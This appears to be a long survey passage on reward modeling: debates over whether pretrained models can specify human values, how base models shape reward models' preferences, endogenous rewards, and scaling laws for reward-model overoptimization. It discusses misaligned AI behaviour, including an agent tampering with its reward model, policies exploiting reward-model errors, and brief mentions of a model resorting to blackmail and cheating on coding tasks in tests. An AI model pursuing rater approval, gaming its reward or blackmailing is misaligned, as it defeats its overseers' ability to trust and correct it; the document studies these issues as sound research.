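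The most technical objection was about which goal training would find first. A capable model can represent anything in its training text, including human values, so the relevant measure is how complex each goal is *given the world model*. Suppose that, inside a pretrained network, it takes 20 bits to specify "what people value" and 17 bits to specify "what the raters will approve of". If training favors simpler goals, so that each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the second goal is 2³, or 8, times as likely as the first. The system would then probably end up with the wrong goal, even if pretraining had reduced the bits needed to specify the right one from a million to 20.

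These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows the real ones. The bias could run the other way. But more data from the same raters won't correct it, because "what the raters will approve of" predicts their ratings at least as well as any other candidate goal. Where the two goals differ, as when labelers preferred summaries that copied whole sentences, the ratings favor the wrong one. Soares recalled a version of this problem from before language models, in which an AI unsure which of the two goals it has been given can build something that only looks good, see that people rate it highly, and conclude that its goal is to win their approval.

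Barnett didn't contest this kind of argument. He was unsure whether it is hard to make a system adopt a chosen goal, and thought there was little strong evidence either way.

### Two meanings of "human values"

One reader who had read the whole thread concluded that the two sides meant different things by "human values". One meaning was what people say when asked what they value or what they would do in some situation. GPT-4 can answer such questions, as can an ordinary person. The other was what people would value if they knew much more and had reflected much more, which Yudkowsky calls coherent extrapolated volition. To work that out, a system would have to come up with new moral ideas and arguments, which this reader thought was about as difficult as original science and far beyond GPT-4.

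Yudkowsky had used the second sense in 2008, when he wrote that no training data can fully define a category like "good", because people haven't yet imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to debate how to classify them.

Barnett agreed that this was the standard for a superintelligence that acts with no human supervision. But Yudkowsky had recommended first building an AI that carries out limited tasks instead. According to an Arbital page, describing a task such as curing cancer without side effects might be simpler than describing everything people value. The page still lists building such an AI as "insanely difficult", one step below "impossibly difficult". Barnett thought that GPT-4's ability to interpret what its users mean was substantial progress on the easier version of the problem.

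Barnett could also quote Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. Yudkowsky would settle for an AI that doesn't kill everyone. He begins with what he doesn't demand, including alignment on exact human values and satisfying answers to moral dilemmas that reasonable people dispute. An ordinary person's moral sense easily covers not killing everyone. Barnett asked why, if the standard is so low, meeting it should take better-than-human judgment.

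He pressed the question by asking whether a very moral and intelligent person who became godlike and kept their moral faculties would destroy the world. Matthew Gray, who posts as Vaniver, answered "probably yes". Gray argued that being a good neighbor doesn't qualify someone as a judge or a general, and that people have thought very little about how to rule everything well. The godlike person would have to leave others free while preventing every catastrophe, and could get that balance wrong in many ways.

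Another commenter thought exotic moral philosophy was irrelevant. They would be satisfied with an AI that obediently builds one useful technology and then shuts itself down, which requires much less than a good ruler's values. They worried that even this takes a lot of information, and that nobody can safely produce the training examples. Developers can't let a superintelligence take actions that destroy the world just to rate them poorly. Leike and colleagues had listed the same problem in 2018 under "unacceptable outcomes".

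The ambiguity matters because reward models can only learn the first kind of values. Labelers choose between two answers in a few minutes, using what they know at the time. This is probably good enough for an assistant that summarizes documents. But a reward model for a system whose decisions are hard to reverse would have to be right about cases its labelers never considered.

### The argument two years later

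Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is mainly concerned with whether an AI would care about human values. They hold that no simple relationship connects what developers intend, what training rewards, the motives the AI develops, and how it acts on those motives once it has more power. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for reproduction but also produced their taste for ice cream. They consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence of its motives, because its makers trained it repeatedly until it sounded friendly.

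In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply on behalf of Mechanize to critics who say its work will destroy the world. They reject the analogy with evolution because natural selection acts only on genes, which contain nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, adjusts every weight directly, and they think it is more like how a brain learns. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely grow up to condemn it, so in that case "you do get what you train for".

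In 2023, Barnett claimed progress on specifying human values but left open whether a model would care about them. Two years later, he and his colleagues go well beyond that, treating the behavior of current models as evidence about what those models want. They compare the book's doubts to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies plans to poison the office. The coworker could have many motives, they argue, but nobody should believe in a murderous one without specific evidence for it.

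The comparison ignores that developers select a model's weights for friendly output, whereas nobody chose the coworker from millions of candidates for bringing cookies. Friendly output from a model is therefore weaker evidence of a friendly motive than the same behavior would be in a person. It's still some evidence, though, and the reply is right that a theory compatible with every observation of today's models gets no support from any of them.

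The book's online appendix lists six observations, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares see these as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human failings, and that they are rare in these models. The list doesn't seem to support either reading well, because a model trained on human text would probably express almost any drive in human ways. A commenter on the essay also noted that human motives can be dangerous too, as they would be in a superintelligent person with selfish aims.

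Neither side in 2025 spends much effort on whether an AI can tell good outcomes from bad, which is the part of the problem where Barnett had claimed progress.

### What a reward head adds

A reward head turns some of a pretrained model's knowledge into a number, so it does for a narrow task what Barnett wanted from GPT-4. The labels it learns from contain little information. A choice between two summaries carries at most one bit. If a label is right 73% of the time, which is how often InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another, it carries about 0.16 bits. At that rate, the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected contain about 10,000 bits, roughly as much information as 200 words of plain English.

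A network could hardly also learn to read from two hundred words. The Atari networks did learn from comparisons without pretraining, but a game score is much simpler than the quality of a text. So the labels probably mostly select, from the distinctions the model learned in pretraining, the ones that best predict what labelers choose.

This makes a reward model a value specification in Barnett's sense. It is explicit, it takes little compute to run, and anyone can query it. Two questions remain even if its scores agree with people's judgments on every text anyone has checked.

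The first question is whether the scores stay accurate once engineers train a policy to raise them. David Krueger, an AI researcher, made the related point in the thread that the same values might be safe in a chatbot but unsafe in a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit any gap between its values and ours. Linch was more hopeful that good judgment in text would carry over.

The second issue is what the trained policy comes to care about. Training only makes high-scoring outputs more probable, through whatever internal motives produce them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, asked Barnett to spell out the plan: query a future model about whether outcomes are good, use its answers as the reward, and train an agent on them. Barnett hesitated to call it a blueprint but said this was basically his proposal. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working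 to his satisfaction if the agent could be made to adopt the intended objective.

Kokotajlo asked which objective the agent would learn. It might aim at whatever the reward model scores highly, even if that requires tampering with the reward model. It might aim at what the reward model *would* score highly when working normally. Or it might aim at being honest and harmless. Where the reward model is accurate and nobody interferes with it, agents with any of these objectives earn the same reward, so the rewards during training don't show which objective an agent has.

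Barnett meant the second. Kokotajlo answered with a case in which, long after training has ended, the agent reads a paper containing a harmful and dishonest text that the reward model happens to score very highly. An honest agent would ignore the text, but an agent with the second objective would reproduce it, even though nobody is scoring the agent any longer. Kokotajlo thought the second objective could plausibly still be enough for safety if the rest of the plan worked, but he was skeptical and wanted to see the argument.

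## What does a reward model inherit from pretraining?

If human comparisons mostly select among distinctions that a language model already makes, two models with different pretraining could learn different rewards from the same comparisons. The early papers couldn't test this, because each team built all its reward models on one family of networks. By 2025, researchers could download many reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, including some where the same developer had trained both a Gemma and a Llama version on the same comparisons.

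### Love and freedom

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian et al., 2025) has a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a question, then examines the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. When the question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest. A Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how much their token rankings differed.

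In their 2026 follow-up, Christian and colleagues tested whether love and freedom were part of a wider pattern. They used a word list, compiled and validated by psychologists, that separates words about individual goals ("agency", such as success and ability) from words about relationships ("communion", such as family and friendship). They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Each answer needs its own pass through the network, so they scored 263 words from the list instead of the whole vocabulary. They then compared the words' ranks, which avoids the problem of different reward models scoring on different scales.

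Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did as answers to "the best thing", and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for "the worst thing", whereas a model that simply gave high scores to words like "love" would rank them high for either question.

The researchers call the effect medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the ranks followed bell curves, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random result from the group with the higher average exceeds one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a great deal. They differ more visibly in their ten highest-scoring tokens, where Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

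A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave a less clear result. When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models favored words about authority and fairness, while Gemma-based models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the two groups differed in the same direction when the question was about the worst thing. A model that ranks "loyalty" high for both questions probably tends to score such words high regardless of the question, which is weaker evidence of a value.

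The ten models are also a small and uneven sample. Five developers made all of them, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the six Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. This test alone can't fully separate the effect of model family from that of size or a developer's methods.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

To find out where the difference comes from, Christian and colleagues recorded the probabilities that the underlying language models, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion), gave to 82 nouns from the agency and communion list. They tested both the plain pretrained versions and the instruction-tuned versions, which had been further trained to follow instructions. The pretrained pair and the instruction-tuned pair both showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for the worst thing.

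The pretrained versions are the more important evidence because they show that at least some of the difference existed before instruction tuning. Most people who build a reward model start from an instruction-tuned model, which Google or Meta has already trained to match its own idea of a good answer. If only the instruction-tuned versions had differed, the reward models might just have inherited the preferences of each company's labelers. The comparison doesn't show how much the companies' later training added, or which part of the pretraining text is responsible.

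The formula behind direct preference optimization, which calculates a reward from the ratio between a policy's probabilities and those of its starting point, can also describe the gap between any two models π₁ and π₂ that can produce the same answers:

r(x, y) = λ·log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

This implicit reward is the reward that would turn π₁ into π₂. As before, c(x) depends only on the prompt. Christian and colleagues applied the formula to two finished models from different companies, neither derived from the other.

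Suppose that two models give the following probabilities, which are invented, when the question is what the greatest thing is:

| Token | π₁ | π₂ | log(π₂/π₁) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Love | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 | −0.32 |
| Freedom | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| A stray symbol | 0.000000001 | 0.000001 | 6.91 | 0.000003 |

At λ = 1, the implicit reward for "Freedom" is 2.3 higher than for "Love". Multiplying each word's probability under π₁ by the exponential of its reward gives its probability under π₂. "Freedom" goes from 0.10 to 0.10 × 4 = 0.40, and "Love" from 0.50 to 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.20.

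The third row shows a problem with the raw formula. The stray symbol gets by far the highest reward because its tiny probability grew a thousandfold, even though neither model would ever answer with it. To correct this, the researchers multiply each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the last column. They tested the correction by fine-tuning a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score recovered the ten words better than the other measures they tried.

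They then calculated the weighted score for a change from Gemma to Llama for each of the 85,517 tokens that the two small instruction-tuned models share. "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last, with only a formatting mark below it. They repeated the calculation for 21 pairs of Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The gap generally grew with model size.

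An implicit reward only describes how one model differs from another, such as Llama from Gemma, and doesn't give either model's values on their own. Two models could both put love far above freedom and still have an implicit reward that favors freedom, if one model's preference for love were slightly weaker.

### Training on identical comparisons

The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from small instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models and trained both on the same comparisons, with the same settings and loss. They used one dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, and samples of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another. They saved a copy of each network every 1,000 training steps and scored the full vocabulary with each copy.

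With the 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Gemma-based and Llama-based models was widest at the start. It narrowed over the first four saved copies, then held steady from about a third of the way through training and never closed. Training on the comparisons moved the two models toward each other, as seen in the words that moved most. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "decision".

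More comparison data reduced the difference between Gemma and Llama, and the choice of dataset mattered little. In these experiments, the reduction took roughly 100,000 comparisons, while Stiennon's team trained its summarization reward models on about 65,000. The 100,000 figure may not apply to other cases, and the researchers report two exceptions.

The first exception is Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. A reward model built on a small Qwen model favored communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the others did not narrow over about 100,000 training comparisons. The second exception is a group of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their Gemma and Llama versions still differed strikingly. These models keep the original unembedding layer next to the reward head, and their training includes a regularizer, an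 extra term that preserves the network's ability to generate text. The regularizer might also preserve the base model's preferences, but Christian and colleagues say it would take more targeted experiments to find out.

Something similar may have affected their own runs, which used low-rank adaptation. This method freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small set of added ones. OpenAI adjusted all the layers of its early reward models. Full training might remove more of the inherited difference, or remove it with fewer comparisons.

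The researchers list other limits. One-word answers restrict which questions they can ask, and models that divide text into tokens differently are hard to compare. The 2025 paper found similar patterns in longer answers, which the researchers call preliminary evidence that the result generalizes. They trained only small models, studied only two dimensions of value closely, and don't know how a network carries the preference from one stage to the next. They expect the top-scoring words to influence any policy trained against these reward models, but they didn't train one to check. A reward model's preference for love or freedom may never show in a policy's long answers on unrelated subjects such as tax law.

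Still, the result shows that the pretrained network can supply some of a reward model's preferences as well as its ability to read, although those preferences are commonly thought to come only from the labelers. Both reward models could read and had the same labels, but they disagreed about what is good. Reward models with similar scores on RewardBench, the public test from which the ten came, can differ in this way, so a developer who picks a base model by its benchmark score would probably not notice the difference.

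### A reward model in every language model?

If pretraining already contributes preferences, developers might not need the comparisons. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general-purpose reward model. They call it the endogenous reward and suggest that it could make the separate reward-modeling stage obsolete.

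Their proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from someone's behavior to a reward that would explain it. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already used this approach at Google DeepMind to extract rewards while fine-tuning language models. Li and colleagues' version needs no additional training:

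1. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit. The probability of a token is proportional to the exponential of its logit.
2. Reinforcement learning has a similar quantity, the Q-value, which is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and acts well afterwards. In one standard version of the theory, the best agent still acts partly at random, and the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/α). The constant α sets how random the agent is.
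3. Assume that the people who wrote the training text chose their words in this way, to maximize some unknown reward. Finding the Q-values that best explain their text is then the same mathematical problem as next-token prediction, so the model's logits are a solution.
4. The reward for one token is its Q-value minus the value of the situation it leads to. Over a whole answer, the values in the middle cancel, which leaves α·log π(y|x) plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

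The last step implies that, of two answers to the same prompt, the one to which the model assigns higher probability gets the higher endogenous reward. The implicit reward reduces to the endogenous reward if the reference model assigns equal probability to all answers of the same length.

The derivation does not depend on what the text is about, so a model trained only on spam would also contain an endogenous reward, one that favors spam. The connection to human values comes entirely from step 3, which assumes that the writers are experts pursuing the true reward. That may be a fair approximation for a small set of excellent answers, but for text from the whole web it amounts to assuming that common answers are good. *LC-ERD* (2026) repeats the proof and describes the result as a reward for the data's "logical consistency", but a common fallacy would also score well by that measure.

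Li and colleagues also prove that the probability the endogenous reward implies that one answer is better than another differs from the true probability by at most αHε/2, where H is the length of the answers in tokens and ε is the largest difference between the model's and the experts' log probabilities for any token in any context. For answers of 200 tokens with α = 1, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 only if ε is below 0.001, which means the model must match the experts' probability for every token, including very rare ones, to within about 0.1%. No real language model is likely to meet that condition, so evidence for the reward's accuracy has to come from experiments.

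In their main experiment, the researchers had reward models choose the better of two answers on a benchmark called RM-Bench. The endogenous reward was right 70.2% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best conventionally trained reward model they tested. That is impressive for a method with no training of its own, but its results varied widely by category. It did far better than the conventional model on chat (84.7% against 69.5%) and worse on mathematics, code and safety. On the benchmark's hard pairs, it was right 49.4% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

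The endogenous reward came from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, whose probabilities already reflected its developer's choices about what a good answer looks like. The result is therefore weak evidence about what pretraining alone provides.

Another of their experiments suggests that a model doesn't contain just one set of values. They gave the same model instructions for different fields and tested how well its endogenous reward predicted preferences in each. On academic preferences, it was right about 77% of the time with the academic instructions and about 30% with the entertainment instructions. The researchers present this as flexibility, which is useful, but because the reward depends on the prompt, somebody still has to decide which standard the model should apply.

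### When the likeliest answer is the goal

A reward model has to do more than rank existing answers, because it will be used to train a policy. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on its own endogenous reward and report that its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. Their argument implies that the method works only once, because the new policy is already the best one for the reward it was trained on.

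Suppose a model is trained with its own log probabilities as the reward, with λ = α = 1 and the usual KL penalty. The exact solution multiplies each answer's probability by exp(log π), which equals that same probability, so every probability is squared and then rescaled. Three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 end up at about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Training therefore keeps the answers in the same order and shifts probability toward those that were already likely.

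Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the most likely answer. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows this for individual tokens and calls the consequence triviality bias. More confidence can help in mathematics, where the most likely answer is often correct. In an essay or story, the most likely answer tends to be a stock phrase, and the paper reports that policies became less varied and more formulaic.

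The raw endogenous reward was still somewhat useful. Wang and colleagues used it to train a Qwen model already fine-tuned on good writing, and the model's score on a test of long-form writing rose from 83.1 to 84.5. The model also improved on seven of eight other measures and got worse on the eighth, a test of creative text. Other language models judged the writing, so these scores reflect those models' standards for good writing.

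The correction adds a second term to the reward, based on the log ratio between the fine-tuned model and the model before fine-tuning. The term shrinks for tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns very high probability. The correction raised the long-form score further, to 86.3, and the literature and arts score from 64.6 to 67.8. The log ratio is an implicit reward derived from the high-quality writing that somebody chose for fine-tuning. The improved version therefore relies on human judgment again, through the choice of examples instead of comparisons.

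Li and colleagues anticipated part of the problem, warning that a model could reward itself for false or harmful outputs that match patterns in its training data. They suggest occasionally correcting the model with human feedback or fixed rules.

### Scoring the wording or the meaning

A developer who does have comparisons can use them to train a reward head, or to train an implicit reward, as direct preference optimization does, so that the model's own probabilities give the score. Earlier studies had found that implicit reward models usually do worse on new data than models with a reward head, which was puzzling because the two kinds can share the same base model, comparisons and loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, looked for the cause.

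"Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?" first rules out a popular explanation, that an implicit reward model has a harder job because it must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. The paper uses Leike and colleagues' example of a task that is easy to check but hard to do, finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. The implicit reward model recognized correct trips in new networks 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model with a reward head, even though it never produced a correct trip itself.

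Their explanation is that a reward head scores the last hidden state, which represents the meaning of the whole answer, while an implicit reward is a sum over the answer's particular tokens. Training an implicit reward model to prefer "Yes, I agree" raises the probability of those words. Because all probabilities must add up to 1, this can lower the probability of "Absolutely", which means the same thing.

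In a simple test, the researchers trained reward heads and implicit reward models to prefer answers that express agreement over answers that express disagreement. Both were perfect on the wordings they had seen. On paraphrases, the reward heads stayed perfect, but the implicit reward models were right only about 2% of the time. That is far worse than guessing, so training had moved their scores for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

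More realistic data gave a milder and more mixed result. This table shows average accuracy for six base models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Reward head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
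| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Similar problems, different wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row goes against the general trend, and Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to later work. So a reward head is much more robust to changes in wording, but it is not always better.

The experiments don't directly refute Li and colleagues' claim, because these implicit reward models learned from comparisons and Li's endogenous reward uses none. But the endogenous reward also depends on the probability of particular words, so it would give a correct answer in an unusual style a low score even if the network's hidden states represented the meaning well. Much of what pretraining provides may be in those hidden states, where a reward head can use information that a sum of token probabilities misses.

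Razin and colleagues' analysis also suggests how Gemma and Llama could learn different rewards from the same labels. To simplify, they assume that only the reward head changes in training. One comparison then changes the score of any other answer in proportion to an inner product:

change in r(new answer) ∝ ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

Each h is the hidden state for an answer. The inner product is large when the new answer resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. Suppose that for some comparison the product is 0.8 for "Love" and 0.2 for "Freedom" in one network, but 0.3 and 0.6 in another. Training on the same label then raises the reward for "Love" four times as much as for "Freedom" in the first network, and half as much in the second. The effect of a labeler's choice on other answers therefore depends on pretraining. Nobody has yet shown that this explains the difference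 between Gemma and Llama, and training in those runs changed more than the head.

### Values or surface features

People's choices usually fit more than one explanation. Someone who keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments carefully may also happen to have chosen only family doctors. A system that learns from these choices could conclude that the person values being informed, or that they like family medicine. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of explanation language models adopt in *Deep Value Benchmark*.

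One experiment paired moral values with superficial features. For instance, a model sees examples in which a user always chooses an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes informally. The model then has to predict whether the same user would choose an assistant that avoids harm but writes informally or one that is fair but writes formally. If it predicts the first, it has generalized from the value rather than the style, and if it predicts the second, the reverse.

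The values came from two established lists, one by the philosopher W. D. Ross and one by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For the superficial features, the researchers chose 20 contrasts that people had rated as shallow and neutral. They tested nine models, including large and small versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3. The models followed the value in only 30% of about 105,000 trials, and every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

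Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Forty examples helped no more than five, as one would expect, since each additional example fits both explanations equally well. Telling the models to go by the deeper value raised the score only to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The score was 51% for tradition but much lower for most other values.

A score below 50% isn't necessarily a mistake, because the examples give no reason to prefer one explanation, and a person who always chose formal writing may really care about formal writing. The researchers accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest paying more attention to differences between models than to the raw score. They checked that people could match each option to its intended value, which is easier than inferring the value from a series of choices. The models could also match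 the options when told which values were involved, so they seem to recognize the values but don't readily infer them as the reason for someone's choices.

The benchmark tests language models that are given examples in a prompt, not reward models whose weights are updated in training, and its newest models date from April 2025. Its results are still relevant to reward learning, where the data can also fit more than one explanation. In 2019, labelers' choices between summaries were consistent with a preference for accuracy and with a preference for text copied from the source, and the policy learned to copy. When the benchmark's examples fit both a deeper and a shallower explanation, the models tended to favor the shallower one, contrary to optimists' hopes for pretrained networks.

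### What this means for ready-made values

John Wentworth hoped that human values are a natural concept that many different learners would arrive at. The word-ranking experiments partly support this. Even the Llama-based reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-ranked words, so the model families have much in common. They differ in how much weight they give to things that nearly everyone considers good.

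People also differ in this way, and Barnett's argument required only that a model judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. A reward model that ranks freedom slightly above love could still meet that standard. His argument is weaker if it depends on pretraining alone, because the endogenous reward, which comes closest to using a model's predictions without anyone's judgment, favors whatever is typical.

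Nobody chose the weighting, which creates a practical difficulty for anyone building a reward model. The labelers didn't choose it, since the same labels gave different results on different base models, and the companies that pretrained those models probably didn't intend it. A developer can reduce the difference with more comparisons, but has to know which values to check. Christian and colleagues were specifically looking for this difference when they found it.

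## Can a policy still exploit a pretrained reward model?

Tests of a reward model use answers that people or other models have already written, but during training it scores the output of a policy that keeps changing in the direction of higher scores. A reward model can therefore do well in the test and badly in training. Ibarz's team saw this on Atari in 2018 with small networks trained from scratch, so it was reasonable to hope that pretraining would help.

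### How the score and the quality come apart

Think of the learned score as true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average out to zero, the highest-scoring answers will tend to have errors in their favor, because a lucky error is one way to get a high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, where quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. Each extra point of score then brings, on average, this many points of quality:

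Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the error has a quarter of the variance of the quality, quality rises on average by 1/1.25, or 0.8, of the rise in score. The policy still improves, though by less than its score suggests. Selection for lucky errors of this kind therefore can't explain why quality eventually falls.

Quality can fall once the policy writes texts unlike those in the comparisons. If the longer answer was better in almost every comparison, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers well past the point where length helps, and the data contain no comparison that would correct the mistake. Pan and colleagues note that even a small rewording produces a text the reward model has probably never seen, which helps explain why scores can change a lot when only the wording does.

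In each round of training, some of the policy's answers get scores that are too high, and training makes similar answers more probable. The next batch contains more of these answers and is less like the comparison data used to train the reward model, so the reward model's errors on it are larger.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, whether the change is good or bad. Suppose that 10% of the reference model's answers flatter the user. If the policy flatters in 60% of its answers and is otherwise unchanged, the divergence is only 0.6·log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4·log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. At λ = 0.1, this policy is optimal under the penalized objective if flattering answers get 0.26 points of extra reward. A type of answer that the reference model gives one time in a million would need about 1.4 extra points to make up half of the policy's answers. So the penalty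 is fairly good at preventing strange text, unless the reward model's error is large, but much worse at stopping a bad habit that the reference model already has.

### Gao's curves

Measuring the fall in quality with human judges would have taken too many labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-weight one from InstructGPT. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights. Every model was a pretrained GPT-3-style network with a reward head. The researchers then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

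They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, has it write n answers to each prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. For best-of-n, the KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n−1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

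reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

R is the gain over the original policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve to the data, and neither is the weight of the KL penalty. R rises more steeply when α is larger and starts to fall sooner when β is larger.

To calculate a point on the best-of-n curve, take n = 1,000. The KL divergence is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. With invented constants α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. The same constants give:

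| n | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, someone who generates 60,000 answers and keeps the proxy's favorite ends up with a worse answer than someone who generates ten.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Their formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory because it implies an infinitely steep rise at the start, where they say it probably doesn't hold.

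Larger proxy reward models did better. With 90,000 comparisons and a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, α stayed about the same and β shrank as the reward model grew, so a policy could be optimized further against a larger reward model before quality fell.

More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going through the same ones four times did not. Larger reward models didn't need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, which is surprising if pretraining has already taught them most of what they need. Some of the researchers' other internal results contradicted this finding, so it may be specific to their setup.

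A larger policy, with 6 billion weights, gained less from training because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. It didn't find the reward model's flaws faster, although a more capable policy might be expected to. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards.

In these experiments, the gold score depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without a KL penalty, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. With the penalty, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence but no measurably higher gold score. Gao and colleagues caution that this could depend on their training settings.

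Their formula also estimates how much it helps to collect fresh comparisons during training. If the constants stay the same and the distances from each round add up, splitting the training into k rounds with a new reward model for each raises the final gold score by β·d·log k. This agrees with what earlier teams found in practice. But fresh comparisons reduce only the part of the problem that β measures, so the loss from selecting outputs that the reward model overrates by chance remains.

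The experiment's main weakness is that it defines the gold model's scores as the truth. In practice, a reward model can differ from its labelers, whose judgments can also differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues measured only the first gap. Their gold and proxy models also came from the same family of pretrained networks, so any flaw that both inherited would not show up as an error.

### What later experiments confirmed and revised

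*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that direct preference optimization and similar methods also overoptimize, even though they train no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the measure of quality, Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these methods with about half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the exact formula matters less than the finding that quality rises and then falls as the divergence grows. Correcting for length during training did not cure overoptimization and may have made it worse.

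Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The argument assumes, for simplicity, that each answer's quality is drawn independently from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the labels give no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of those 2M, and the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve grows only as √(2·log N). Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the achievable gain by only about 41%. The result also suggests that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons,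 because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

In this simplified world, learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about similar answers. Pretrained networks are useful because they generalize from one answer to others, so the theory leaves out much of what pretraining provides. The formula still did well in experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score. But plain log M explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root. They tested only best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of answers they had already generated, and left human labels and actual policy training to future work.

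Researchers have also tried to make reward scores more conservative. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which averaging several reward models, or lowering uncertain scores, reduced the damage from exploitation.

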